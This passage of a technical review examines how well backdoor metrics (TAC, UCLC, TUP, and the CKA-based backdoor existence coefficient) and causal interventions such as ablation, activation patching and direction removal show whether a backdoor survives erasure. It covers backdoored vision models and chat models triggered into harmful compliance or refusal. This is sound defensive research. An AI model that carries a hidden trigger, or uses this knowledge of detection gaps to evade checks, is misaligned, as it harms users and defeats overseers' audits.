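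A high TUP does not establish that a channel affects the output. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* describes UCLC as an estimate of a channel's influence on later layers. On that description, a high TUP would identify channels that both respond to the trigger and affect the output. But Zheng and colleagues' formula for UCLC contains only the weights leading up to the channel. In the previous section's example, Repair B disconnected a channel by setting its outgoing weight to zero. This changes neither the channel's TAC nor its UCLC, so its TUP would not change either. To find out whether a response affects the output, a researcher has to examine the outgoing weights or intervene on the activations.

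TUP does not track attack success either. On Tiny ImageNet, DFST with 5% of images poisoned had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a TUP of 3.06, while Adap-Patch with 0.3% poisoned had a higher TUP, 3.50, but an ASR of only 0.26%.

### How an average or a choice of layer can hide a backdoor

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) introduced DFBA, an attack that needs no data or retraining and whose backdoor uses one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, DFBA had by far the highest TAC of the ten attacks, but its TUP was only 10.2, compared with 16.2 for BadNets and 21.0 for BppAttack with 5% poisoned images. The contrast was greater on Tiny ImageNet, where DFBA had a TAC of 959 and a TUP of 3.9.

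Much of the discrepancy comes from how the study summarises the channels. It reports the highest TAC in the final convolutional layer but the average TUP. That layer has 512 channels in ResNet-18. If 511 of them have a TUP of 2 and the backdoor channel has a TUP of 4,000, the average is about 9.8, the same as in a model where every channel has a TUP of 9.8. Either the highest value or the median would distinguish the two models, since these are 4,000 and 2 in the first model and both 9.8 in the second.

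Using only the highest value has the opposite weakness, because it misses a backdoor spread across many channels, as in Grond. Both kinds of backdoor exist, so a single summary number is not enough. A plot of all the channels, sorted from highest to lowest, would show a lone peak for DFBA and a broad, low curve for Grond.

The choice of layer can also hide a backdoor, since TAC and TUP measured in the final convolutional layer can both understate a backdoor whose main channel is in another layer. Iwahana and colleagues defend measuring at the last hidden layer because the effects of earlier channels accumulate there before they reach the output. This is a good argument for a working backdoor, because the class scores are computed from that layer alone and cannot change unless its activations do. The argument is weaker after erasure, because if a repair has cut the connections leading out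 of a trigger-detecting channel in the middle of the network, the last hidden layer may look normal while the detector is intact.

### Whether the measures agree

If TAC, UCLC and TUP all measured the strength of a backdoor, they should rank the models similarly. The study checks this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation among the three averaged 0.50 within a dataset and 0.27 when all 76 models were pooled. Pooling lowers the figure because activations have different scales on different datasets. For example, TAC for BadNets with 5% poisoned images was 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

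Even these modest figures overstate the agreement, because TUP is calculated from TAC and UCLC. The pooled correlation between TAC and UCLC alone was 0.05. The pooled figure of 0.27 is also quite uncertain, because models with the same attack are similar and don't count as independent evidence. The study resampled whole attacks to account for this and got a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.52. By comparison, measures of how much a trigger changes the image had an average correlation of 0.69 within a dataset.

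Failed attacks might explain some of this, because a backdoor that never formed should leave little trace. Removing the models with an attack success rate below 60% left 61 of the 76. The pooled correlation among the parameter measures barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.24. Their correlation with the measures of how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones fell from 0.35 to 0.29, which suggests that some of that correlation reflected only whether the attack had worked.

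Grond had the smallest values on the parameter measures overall, whether or not failed attacks are included. Only one of its eight models had an ASR of at least 80%, so the study trained that one 14 more times, and all 15 runs reached that threshold. Their UCLC was at most 4.60 and their TUP at most 1.87, while 28 models with four other attacks had a UCLC of at least 6.04 and a TUP of at least 3.61. The TAC ranges overlapped. Grond therefore produces low UCLC and TUP values repeatedly, even when the backdoor works.

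### Small responses and failed repairs

The study also compares its measurements with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Some of these defences detect backdoors or poisoned images. Others repair the model, and their result is the ASR that remains after the repair. The study correlates its measurements with these results after removing the effects of the dataset and of the original ASR, since a weak attack is easier to defeat.

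The results of pruning and repair methods were most closely associated with the parameter measures. The results of defences that reconstruct the trigger were most closely associated with the measures of how much the trigger changes the image. No measure predicted the results of every defence. Part of the association with the parameter measures is built in, because one repair method uses UCLC to choose which channels to prune. Still, the association fits what Xu, Liu and colleagues found when they tried to remove Grond. After pruning, the ASR averaged over four methods was 92% for the Grond model with 5% poisoned images and 34% for BadNets. After fine-tuning, the ASR averaged over five methods was 93% for Grond and 30% for BadNets.

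A small response before erasure does not mean the backdoor will be easy to remove. Many repair methods look for unusually responsive channels or unusually large weights, so they may miss a backdoor that has neither.

### What carries over to repaired models

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* measured TAC, UCLC and TUP in models with working and failed backdoors, but did not measure them again after a repair, so any conclusion about erasure is an inference from its results. A failed backdoor is also not quite the same as a removed one, because a repaired network once had a working trigger detector that the repair may have left behind, while a network that never learned to detect the trigger has no such detector.

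Comparing one model before and after erasure reduces some of these problems, because the trigger, dataset and architecture stay the same and so cannot account for a change in TAC. There is also some evidence that the size of the response is more informative within a single attack. In the study's repeated runs of WaNet, two models with weaker backdoors had TUPs of 5.5 and 6.6, while the others had TUPs between 8.9 and 9.6. This pattern is not reliable, though, since of the two Adap-Patch models on CIFAR-10, the one with the lower ASR had the higher TAC.

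A repair changes the weights, so it can also lower the response without removing the backdoor. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the highest TAC from 4.0 to 1.0. The channel may really have become less sensitive to the trigger, or its incoming weights may have shrunk to a quarter of their size while its outgoing weights grew fourfold, leaving its contribution to the output unchanged. The response may also have moved to other channels or be stronger in an unmeasured layer. A fall in TAC is much better evidence of erasure if it appears in several layers, if the sorted values of all the channels approach those of clean models, and if the outgoing weights have not grown to compensate.

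## The backdoor existence coefficient: comparing the repaired model with backdoored and clean ones

TAC measures how strongly each channel responds to the trigger, but not whether a repaired model as a whole is closer to the backdoored model or to a clean one. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), a single score scaled so that the clean reference model is at 0 and the backdoored model is at 1. Many of their repaired models had a high BEC and an ASR near zero, so they concluded that the backdoors in these models were dormant. However, the score depends on a similarity measure that is unaffected by the size of the response, and a repaired model resembles the backdoored one partly because it started from the same weights.

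### From activations to a score

In each layer of the backdoored model, the researcher first computes the TAC of every channel and selects the channels most sensitive to the trigger. The researcher then takes the channels with the same indices in the repaired and clean models. The formula does not specify how many channels to select.

Next, the researcher runs the same triggered images through all three models. For n images, each model gives a table with n rows, one per image, and one column for every position in every selected channel. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two such tables are. In its common linear form, the researcher first subtracts each column's mean and then computes

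CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two centred tables and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the means keeps constant offsets in the activations from skewing the result, as the tutorial *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail* explains.

An equivalent way to calculate CKA is easier to interpret. For each model, the dot products of every pair of centred rows form an n × n table of how similarly the model represents each pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two models' tables. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) uses this form to show that CKA matches a method based on distances between pairs of inputs, if that method includes the same centring. CKA is 1 if two models arrange the images in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. If each model gives one number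 per image, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' numbers.

For each layer, the researcher computes two similarities: S_rep, between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean, between the clean and backdoored models. The last step rescales them and averages over the N layers:

BEC = (1/N) · Σ (S_rep − S_clean) / (S_back − S_clean)

S_back is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If S_rep is 0.8 and S_clean is 0.5 in some layer, that layer's score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In that layer, the repaired model is somewhat closer to the backdoored model than to the clean one.

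The study appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Zhu and colleagues' slides list the same three steps as the preprint, and the published abstract differs from the preprint's only in minor wording.

### High scores after apparently successful repairs

Zhu and colleagues applied BEC to models they had repaired with six erasure methods. In a plot covering three attacks and three of the methods, many models had an ASR close to zero but still had a high BEC. In the full comparison, BEC was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, and notably high after FST. However, the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 was 2.4% after FST and 6.8% after i-BAU, so ASR and BEC rank these two methods in opposite order.

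Their explanation is that SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU have training objectives resembling adversarial training, while FST mainly disrupts activations by resetting a layer. In adversarial training, the defender searches for small input changes that make the model fail, then trains the model to classify the changed inputs correctly. SAU and i-BAU do this with images. FT-SAM similarly trains the model to withstand small weight changes that raise its error.

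This explanation fits the earlier account of why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. An adversarial change to an image may activate a channel that is inactive on clean images, and training can then change the weights leading into that channel. FST fine-tunes only on clean images, so it is unlikely to change a trigger detector in an earlier layer.

The other two methods, NC and NAD, often failed outright. NC, which relies on reconstructing the trigger, did not change ASR to two decimal places for four of the seven attacks. This suggests that it found no backdoor and left the model unchanged. An unchanged model has a BEC of exactly 1. NAD left an ASR of 0.7% for the WaNet attack but 75% for the LF attack.

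With results this uneven, a score averaged over attacks is a poor guide to any particular repaired model. Xu and colleagues likewise concluded that whether removal succeeds depends on the specific combination of attack, set-up and method. For one attack in BackdoorBench, the test suite that Zhu and colleagues also used, Xu's team found that the suite's own versions of fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning did not remove the backdoor in any of eight training runs.

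Zhu and colleagues also displayed the activations of the last four convolutional layers as images, with the channels sorted by their TAC in the backdoored model. The repaired and backdoored models showed similar patterns, with strong activations in the trigger-sensitive channels. The images add to the CKA evidence because they show how strong the activations are, which CKA cannot measure.

### What CKA leaves out

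Multiplying all of a model's activations by the same number does not change CKA, because the number cancels out. A repair that shrinks the response of every selected channel a hundredfold can therefore leave the repaired model with a similarity of 1 to the backdoored model. *Lie Detector* (2025), which uses CKA to detect backdoors by comparing two models, treats this as an advantage, since activations in different architectures have different scales. Ignoring scale also helps with the arbitrary scaling that makes TAC hard to compare. But a hundredfold smaller response is usually harmless unless the next layer's weights have grown to compensate, and BEC does not show whether they have.

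Subtracting the means causes a more serious problem, because BEC uses only triggered images. If the trigger adds the same amount to a channel on every image, that amount is part of the column's mean. Subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the differences between triggered images. But a backdoor with one trigger and one target class needs exactly this kind of constant shift, towards the target class.

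For example, suppose a layer has one selected channel, reduced to a single number for each image, and we have three test images. In the backdoored model, the trigger raises this number by 4 on each image. The table compares three possible repairs, with CKA measured against the backdoored model.

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger | TAC | CKA, triggered images only | CKA, images with and without trigger |
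|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response removed | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Response shrunk | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | 0.041, 0.042, 0.043 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Response kept | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 4.2, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.998 |

If the clean model's similarity is 0.5, the repair that removed the response completely gets a layer score of 1, the same as the backdoored model, and the repair that left the response at full strength gets −1. These scores are reversed because CKA computed on triggered images alone reflects only the small differences of 0.1 between images.

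In real layers, a trigger's effect usually varies with the image, and some of that variation comes from the trigger detector, so BEC does pick up part of the backdoor. How much it picks up depends on the attack. A sticker that covers the same pixels in every image produces the same activations across images wherever a filter's receptive field contains only the sticker, and these positions add nothing to CKA. A trigger blended into the whole image interacts with the image's content everywhere.

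Computing CKA on the triggered and untriggered versions of the images together largely solves this problem, as the last column shows. The constant shift caused by the trigger then separates the two halves of the set, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it. The scaling problem remains, since the shrunken response still has a similarity of 1, but reporting TAC alongside CKA would reveal the shrinkage.

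Linear CKA also depends on the number of images. With only two images, it is 1 for any two models, provided each model responds differently to the two images. Centring makes one row the negative of the other, so both models have the same table of dot products up to a scale factor. The effect weakens as images are added, but even unrelated random activations can have a CKA close to 1 when there are many more columns than images. This is a particular problem in early convolutional layers. A full-resolution layer for 32×32-pixel images has 1,024 positions per channel, so ten selected channels give more than 10,000 columns. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) criticises CKA more generally for behaving differently at different scales of data, and proposes an alternative that takes more account of the data's local structure.

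CKA is also undefined if either model's activations are constant. If a repair prunes all the selected channels in a layer, every entry in the table becomes zero and the formula becomes 0/0. None of the six erasure methods Zhu and colleagues tested uses pruning, so this would not have affected their scores. But anyone applying BEC to a pruned model would have to decide how to treat such layers.

### How the rescaling can distort a score

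The rescaling adds problems of its own. Consider three layers of one repaired model:

| Layer | Repaired to backdoored | Clean to backdoored | Layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 |

In layer 1, all three models are nearly identical. The repaired model is only 0.02 more similar to the backdoored model than the clean one is, but the full range from clean to backdoored is only 0.05, so the score is 0.4. A slightly different clean model would change the score a lot. The score would be 0.5 if the clean model's similarity were 0.94, and 0.25 if it were 0.96. Training the clean model with another random seed could easily change its similarity by that much.

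Layer 3 has a negative score because the repaired model is less similar to the backdoored model than the clean one is. Zhu and colleagues give the range of BEC as 0 to 1, but the formula allows negative values, and they can be large. If similarity to the backdoored model is 0.95 for the clean model and 0.85 for the repaired one, the layer's score is −2. A negative score might mean that the repair has overcorrected, or that it has damaged ordinary features that the backdoored and clean models share.

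A separate group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, noticed the negative values when they used BEC to evaluate BI-BAU, their own erasure method. They wanted evidence of what they call complete unlearning, in which no effect of the backdoor remains and the model handles clean inputs about as well as a clean model. To keep the scores between 0 and 1, they passed BEC through an S-shaped function:

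adjusted BEC = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(BEC − 0.5)))

This keeps the order of the scores but changes what they mean. A clean model now scores 0.12 and the backdoored model 0.88. A model with a BEC of −0.2 scores 0.06, which looks like an especially thorough repair and hides that the original value was outside the expected range. Adjusted scores also can't be compared with original ones.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also used only the last 10 of the 20 convolutional layers in ResNet-18, because early layers capture more general features and are more susceptible to noise. This avoids many layers like layer 1 in the table, but it can hide a surviving trigger detector. Suppose a repair leaves the first ten layers unchanged and makes the last ten match the clean model. The original BEC is 0.5, since half the layers score 1 and half score 0. Over the last ten layers alone, BEC is 0, even though any detector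 in the first ten is intact. Listing the two similarities for every layer would avoid this problem and show which scores depend on tiny differences.

In a ResNet, it also matters where in each block the researcher records the activations. A shortcut carries the block's input around its convolutions and adds it to their output, so the convolutions' output is only part of what the next block receives. When Xu and colleagues pruned channels by masking them in the network's last convolution, almost nothing changed because the shortcut bypassed it, so they switched to masking the combined output that the classifier receives. A BEC computed from the convolutions alone could differ from one computed from the combined outputs.

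### Similarity that the repaired model inherits

A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, but a clean reference model usually does not. The repaired model would therefore probably resemble the backdoored model more than the clean model does, even if erasure had removed the backdoor completely.

Suppose two clean models, trained from different random starting points, have a similarity of 0.5 in some layer. After light fine-tuning, one of them has a similarity of 0.8 to its original version. The formula then gives 0.6, the same as in the first worked example, although no backdoor was ever present. A BEC of 0.6 can therefore occur whether a backdoor is largely intact or gone.

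Selecting trigger-sensitive channels reduces this problem but does not remove it, because many of these channels also respond to ordinary features, and the repaired model inherits those responses too. Subtracting the means makes the problem worse, because it removes the constant part of the trigger response and leaves the ordinary differences between images.

The ranking of the erasure methods has the same ambiguity. FST may have a high BEC because it leaves the trigger detector in place, or because it changes the earlier layers very little. SAU and i-BAU may have lower scores because they weaken the detector, or because they change everything more. Clean accuracy is only a rough check, since a network can change a great deal internally and still classify equally well. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, SAU lowered average clean accuracy from 89.9% to 83.8% and i-BAU lowered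 it to 86.8%, so both methods affected more than the backdoor. But in a test by Zhu and colleagues that added slight noise to each image, accuracy was nearly the same after SAU (91.3%) as after FST (91.6%).

Zhu and colleagues have some support for their interpretation, because BEC correlates with how easily an attacker can re-activate the backdoor. Inheritance could contribute to that correlation, since a model that has changed little overall is also likely to keep more of its backdoor.

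### Two more sources of bias

The choice of channels may inflate BEC. The researcher picks the backdoored model's most trigger-sensitive channels and compares them with the channels that have the same numbers in the clean model. Channel numbers do not match between separately trained models, so this is in effect a random selection from the clean model, which is likely to lower its similarity. CKA does not depend on the order of the channels, but it cannot correct for which channels were selected. If a better match would raise the clean model's similarity from 0.5 to 0.7, a repaired model with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.33 instead of 0.6. Selecting the clean model's channels by their own TAC, or using all the channels in the layer, would make the comparison fairer.

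The mix of classes in the test images also matters. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a critique of CKA, argues that it combines models' agreement about categories with their agreement about individual inputs. When the inputs span many categories, agreement about categories dominates, and CKA mostly measures whether both models are good at the same task. In that paper's tests on vision models, the models with the most similar representations under CKA had the lowest capacity.

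BEC's triggered images usually come from many classes, so the same thing could happen here. In the early and middle layers, all three models probably separate the classes to some extent, which raises both similarities and makes the rescaling more sensitive. In the last layers, the backdoored model groups most triggered images with the target class, while the repaired and clean models still separate them by true class. A low BEC there may partly reflect that the repaired model now classifies the images correctly, which ASR had already shown. Computing CKA separately within each original class and averaging the results would reduce both effects.

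### Controls for inherited similarity

The simplest control is to compute the same score on the same channels for images without the trigger. A clean image does not set off the backdoor, so a high score on clean images must come mainly from inherited ordinary features. If BEC is 0.6 on triggered images and 0.58 on clean ones, nearly all of the similarity could be inherited. Scores of 0.6 and 0.1 would instead show similarity specific to triggered images, which is much harder to explain without the backdoor. This comparison still misses a constant trigger response, so it needs to be used with TAC or the combined set of images.

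Another control uses channels that barely respond to the trigger. The researcher selects the same number of low-TAC channels in each layer and repeats the calculation. If these channels score as high as the trigger-sensitive ones, the repaired model has stayed close to the backdoored model everywhere. The two groups' activations should vary by similar amounts on clean images, because a nearly inactive channel has a low TAC only because it barely responds to any input, and its CKA would be mostly noise.

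Neither published procedure for BEC includes clean images or low-TAC channels, and nobody appears to have reported using either as a control. Both controls would take little compute, since they require no new training and use the same three models.

An exactly purified model would give a better zero point than the clean model because, like the repaired model, it is derived from the backdoored model, but it was trained on the real trigger with correct labels. Suppose its similarity to the backdoored model is 0.75 in a layer where the repaired model's is 0.8. The repaired model's score is then (0.8 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, compared with 0.6 when the clean model sets the zero point. However, an exactly purified model may still respond internally to the trigger even if its outputs are correct, so the researcher would first have to check its TAC.

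Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained models of this kind, which they call idealised backdoor unlearning. On CIFAR-10, these models had an average ASR of 0.4%, and their clean accuracy was 3 points lower than before the repair. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used them as the best-case comparison when testing whether a backdoor could be restored, but they kept the ordinary clean model as the zero point in the BEC formula.

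A researcher could measure inheritance most directly by applying the same repair to a never-poisoned twin and computing the similarity between the twin before and after. The result would show how much similarity the method leaves when there is no backdoor to remove. If that similarity is 0.8, a similarity of 0.8 between the repaired and backdoored models is no evidence that a backdoor has survived. If the repaired and backdoored models instead have a similarity of 0.95, the repair has changed the trigger-sensitive channels less than it normally changes such channels, which would be a warning sign.

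This control takes more work because none of BackdoorBench's supplied attack-and-defence pipelines runs its erasure methods on clean models. Xu and colleagues had to use their own scripts to make such comparisons, and in an early draft they subtracted the pre-repair difference twice. This error made the repair appear to harm a clean model nearly twice as much, by 4.48 points instead of 2.34. A control for BEC would need to use the same images, channels and layers for both pairs of models.

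## Testing whether the remaining response still drives the output

A repaired model can still respond to the trigger internally without the response affecting its output. Repair B in the three-channel example had this result because it set the second channel's outgoing weight to zero. TAC and CKA don't measure whether a response affects the output, so researchers have to change the response and check whether the output changes.

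### Readable and used responses

A response is readable if a classifier trained on the model's activations can predict whether the trigger was present. The model uses the response if changing it changes the output.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained such classifiers, called probes, on the backdoored chat models Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. From the first layer on, the probes recognised triggered prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the trigger is part of the prompt and a probe could probably find it in a clean model's activations too.

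The clearest evidence that a feature can identify triggered prompts without driving the output is from Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a language model that continues English prompts in French after a three-word Latin phrase. They split its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. At layer 15, one feature in the output of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) identified triggered prompts with a perfect score. Yet removing the selected features there had no effect, and strengthening one switched only 1% of ordinary prompts to French. By contrast, removing features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to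 French from 82% to 3%.

Conversely, probes can miss a signal that the model is using. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, trained probes to tell French from English text in the same model. In layers 17 to 26, these probes classified triggered prompts as English, but corrupting the activation at the last trigger token in any layer prevented the switch to French.

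### Three interventions

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation of a channel or attention head with zero, an average, or its value on the same input without the trigger. The last option undoes only the trigger's effect. In the three-channel example, it lowers the target class's lead on the triggered image from +2.0 to −2.0 in the backdoored model, so the attack fails. After Repair A the lead falls only from −1.9 to −2.0, and after Repair B it does not change.

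In a repaired model, this test has to use the class scores, because ASR is already near zero and cannot fall much further.

Activation patching works in the other direction, by copying an activation from a triggered run into a run without the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues describe three passes through the model. The first records activations on the triggered input, the second uses a corrupted version that no longer sets off the backdoor, and the third repeats the second with one recorded activation copied in. The effect of that activation is then

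recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

where the score might be the target class's lead. The corrupted input should resemble the triggered one as closely as possible. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the real trigger.

In the three-channel example, copying the second channel's triggered value of 4.2 into the clean run raises the target's lead from −1.8 to +2.2, so the backdoored model gives the attacker's output without any trigger. The same copy within Repair B has no effect, because Repair B left the trigger detector in place but removed its connection to the target class. Researchers can also copy activations from the backdoored model into the repaired one. Putting the backdoored model's 4.2 into Repair A gives a lead of +2.2, because Repair A removed the detector but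 left the connection.

The third intervention removes or adds a direction, which is useful when the response is spread over many channels. If h is a layer's activations and d is a direction of length 1, the part of h that lies along d is (h·d)d. Subtracting it gives

h' = h − (h·d)d

Suppose a layer has two channels and the trigger shifts their activations by (3, 4). This shift has length 5, so its unit direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Adding the trigger to a clean image with activations (2, 1) changes them to (5, 5). For the triggered image, h·d = 7, and removing the component along d gives h' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). For the clean image, h·d = 2, and h' is also (0.8, −0.6), so later layers receive the same activations for both images.

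The projection also removed the clean image's own component along d, which the model may need for ordinary classification. Subtracting the full shift of (3, 4) from the triggered image would restore (2, 1) exactly, but subtracting it from the clean image would give (−1, −3). Subtraction therefore suits inputs known to contain the trigger, while projection can be applied to any input.

### A trigger direction in vision transformers

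In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues tested whether a single direction controls a backdoor when the trigger is known. They used ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The models covered seven attacks, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token. It classifies the image from an additional token, CLS, which collects information from the patches.

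They found the direction by computing the signed version of TAC for each whole layer on training images, once from the CLS token and once from all the tokens together.

The summary covers the 33 models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. Adding the all-token direction at one layer sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. The CLS direction had a weaker effect: adding it sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it raised the share of triggered images classified correctly to 21.3%.

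They then applied the projection to the weights. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes into the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − r rᵀW

so it can no longer write anything along r. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to distortion of the image by the trigger. The weight edit probably did better than subtraction because it affects every layer, whereas after a subtraction at one layer, later layers can write the direction back.

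The exception was CIFAR-100 with the Blended attack, which mixes a fixed picture into the whole image. With 5% of images poisoned, ASR fell from 99.5% to only 53.9%, so one direction evidently did not capture all of that backdoor.

The layer at which the interventions worked depended on the trigger. With a fixed patch, as in BadNets and TrojanNN, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, but the CLS direction generally became effective later than it did with distributed triggers such as WaNet, SSBA and BPP. Different image patches contain different parts of a fixed trigger, so the model needs position-specific detectors before it can combine their results. Distributed triggers make slight changes throughout the image, which the model can detect in each patch separately. Their signal reached the CLS token earlier, at around layer 5 or 6 for SSBA. A researcher who examined only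 the CLS token in early layers could therefore miss a working backdoor of either kind, especially one triggered by a fixed patch.

All these models had working backdoors, so the study shows that the response was used before erasure. A repaired model would need the same tests, using both a newly computed direction and the backdoored model's original one. Tests with the new direction show whether the remaining response has an effect, and tests with the original direction show whether later layers would still produce the attacker's output if the original response came back.

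### Attention heads and the scoring of repaired outputs

Yu and colleagues used interventions to find the attention heads behind three backdoors in their chat models. One changed a news classifier's label, one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. They averaged each head's activation at the last token over triggered prompts, copied this average into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became:

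causal indirect effect = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here x is the clean prompt, y′ is the attacker's output, and n is that output's length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so long outputs don't score lower just for being long.

They then removed the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of all heads. In a separate test, they summed the average activations of those heads to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The table shows the result for the best layer, with vectors built from random heads as a control.

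| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
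| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

The random vectors had little effect, which suggests that the chosen heads matter. But the random vectors may also have been shorter than the backdoor vector, and a smaller change usually has less effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this problem in a vision model by comparing each removal with a random change of the same size.

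For the fixed refusal, ASR counts only the exact sentence that the attacker trained into the model. An independent researcher repeated this experiment on both models with 256 new prompts and had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2's ASR was 65%, but many of the other answers were refusals worded slightly differently, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting all refusals gave about 99%, so removing the heads had done almost nothing to stop the trigger from making the model refuse.

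The researcher proposed a behavioural attack success rate (BASR), which compares the answers with those the model gives when there is no trigger:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

After the backdoor vector was subtracted, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so its BASR was 54%. For Qwen2.5, the shares were 20.7% and 73.8%, for a BASR of 72%. Measured by BASR, subtracting the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, compared with 95% and 75% when measured by ASR. The best layer also depended on the score used. In Llama-2, ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

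The case against exact matching is convincing, but BASR can also count failures that the backdoor did not cause. If an intervention damaged a model until it wrote nonsense, BASR would be 100% even with no backdoor left. The head-removal experiment did damage both models, which began to refuse harmless requests without the trigger. Reporting refusals and wrong answers separately, on prompts with and without the trigger, would help distinguish a surviving backdoor from a broken model.

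Some damage is likely whenever a backdoor shares components with ordinary behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that, in the Gaperon models, the heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in at least one of them, was between 0.18 and 0.43.

### Training a new final layer on frozen features

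Removing the second channel in Repair B has no effect on the output, which correctly shows that the model is not using the response. It does not show that the response is harmless, because a later change to the final layer could reconnect it. A researcher can test for this by freezing every layer except the last:

1. Run clean and triggered images through the repaired model and record the activations that enter the final layer.
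2. Train a new final layer on these activations, with correct labels for the clean images and the attacker's label for a few triggered ones.
3. Measure ASR and clean accuracy on images not used in this training.
4. Repeat the procedure with a clean reference model, using the same images and the same number of training steps.

Clean images alone would not be enough to raise the attack success rate (ASR), since FST also starts from a fresh final layer and trains on clean images, yet its ASR stays low.

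This test is narrower than retuning the whole model because the frozen layers cannot learn a new trigger detector, so any success must come from a response that was already there. The trigger shifts the activations by a length of 4.0 in Repair B, but only about 0.14 in Repair A. To produce the same effect on the output in Repair A, the new layer would need weights about 28 times as large, and ordinary differences between images could easily mask such a small activation shift.

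The clean reference is necessary because a new layer with enough data and very large weights could learn to use even a clean model's ordinary reaction to a sticker. The test therefore compares how many triggered examples are needed for each model, or how high ASR rises with the same few examples. In a similar test, Yu and colleagues trained probes on frozen activations, but to detect the trigger in models whose backdoors still worked.

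If a repair cuts a detector's route to the output in the middle of the network, this test can miss the detector, as can TAC measured at the last hidden layer. Repeating the test from earlier layers and retraining all the later ones would cover this case, but retraining more layers makes it easier for them to learn a backdoor from scratch.

### When an intervention has no effect

A null result is hard to interpret if the backdoor has parallel routes. Suppose two channels each raise the target's score by 3, and the attack succeeds if the score rises by more than 2. Removing either channel leaves a rise of 3, so the attack still works and each channel looks irrelevant. Removing both stops the attack. In Kulumba and colleagues' model, no single attention head in the early layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20% to 25%. Testing heads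 one at a time could easily have suggested that none of them mattered.

Later components can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one layer of attention heads in a language model is removed, a later layer appears to take over its function. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the other components make up 0.3.

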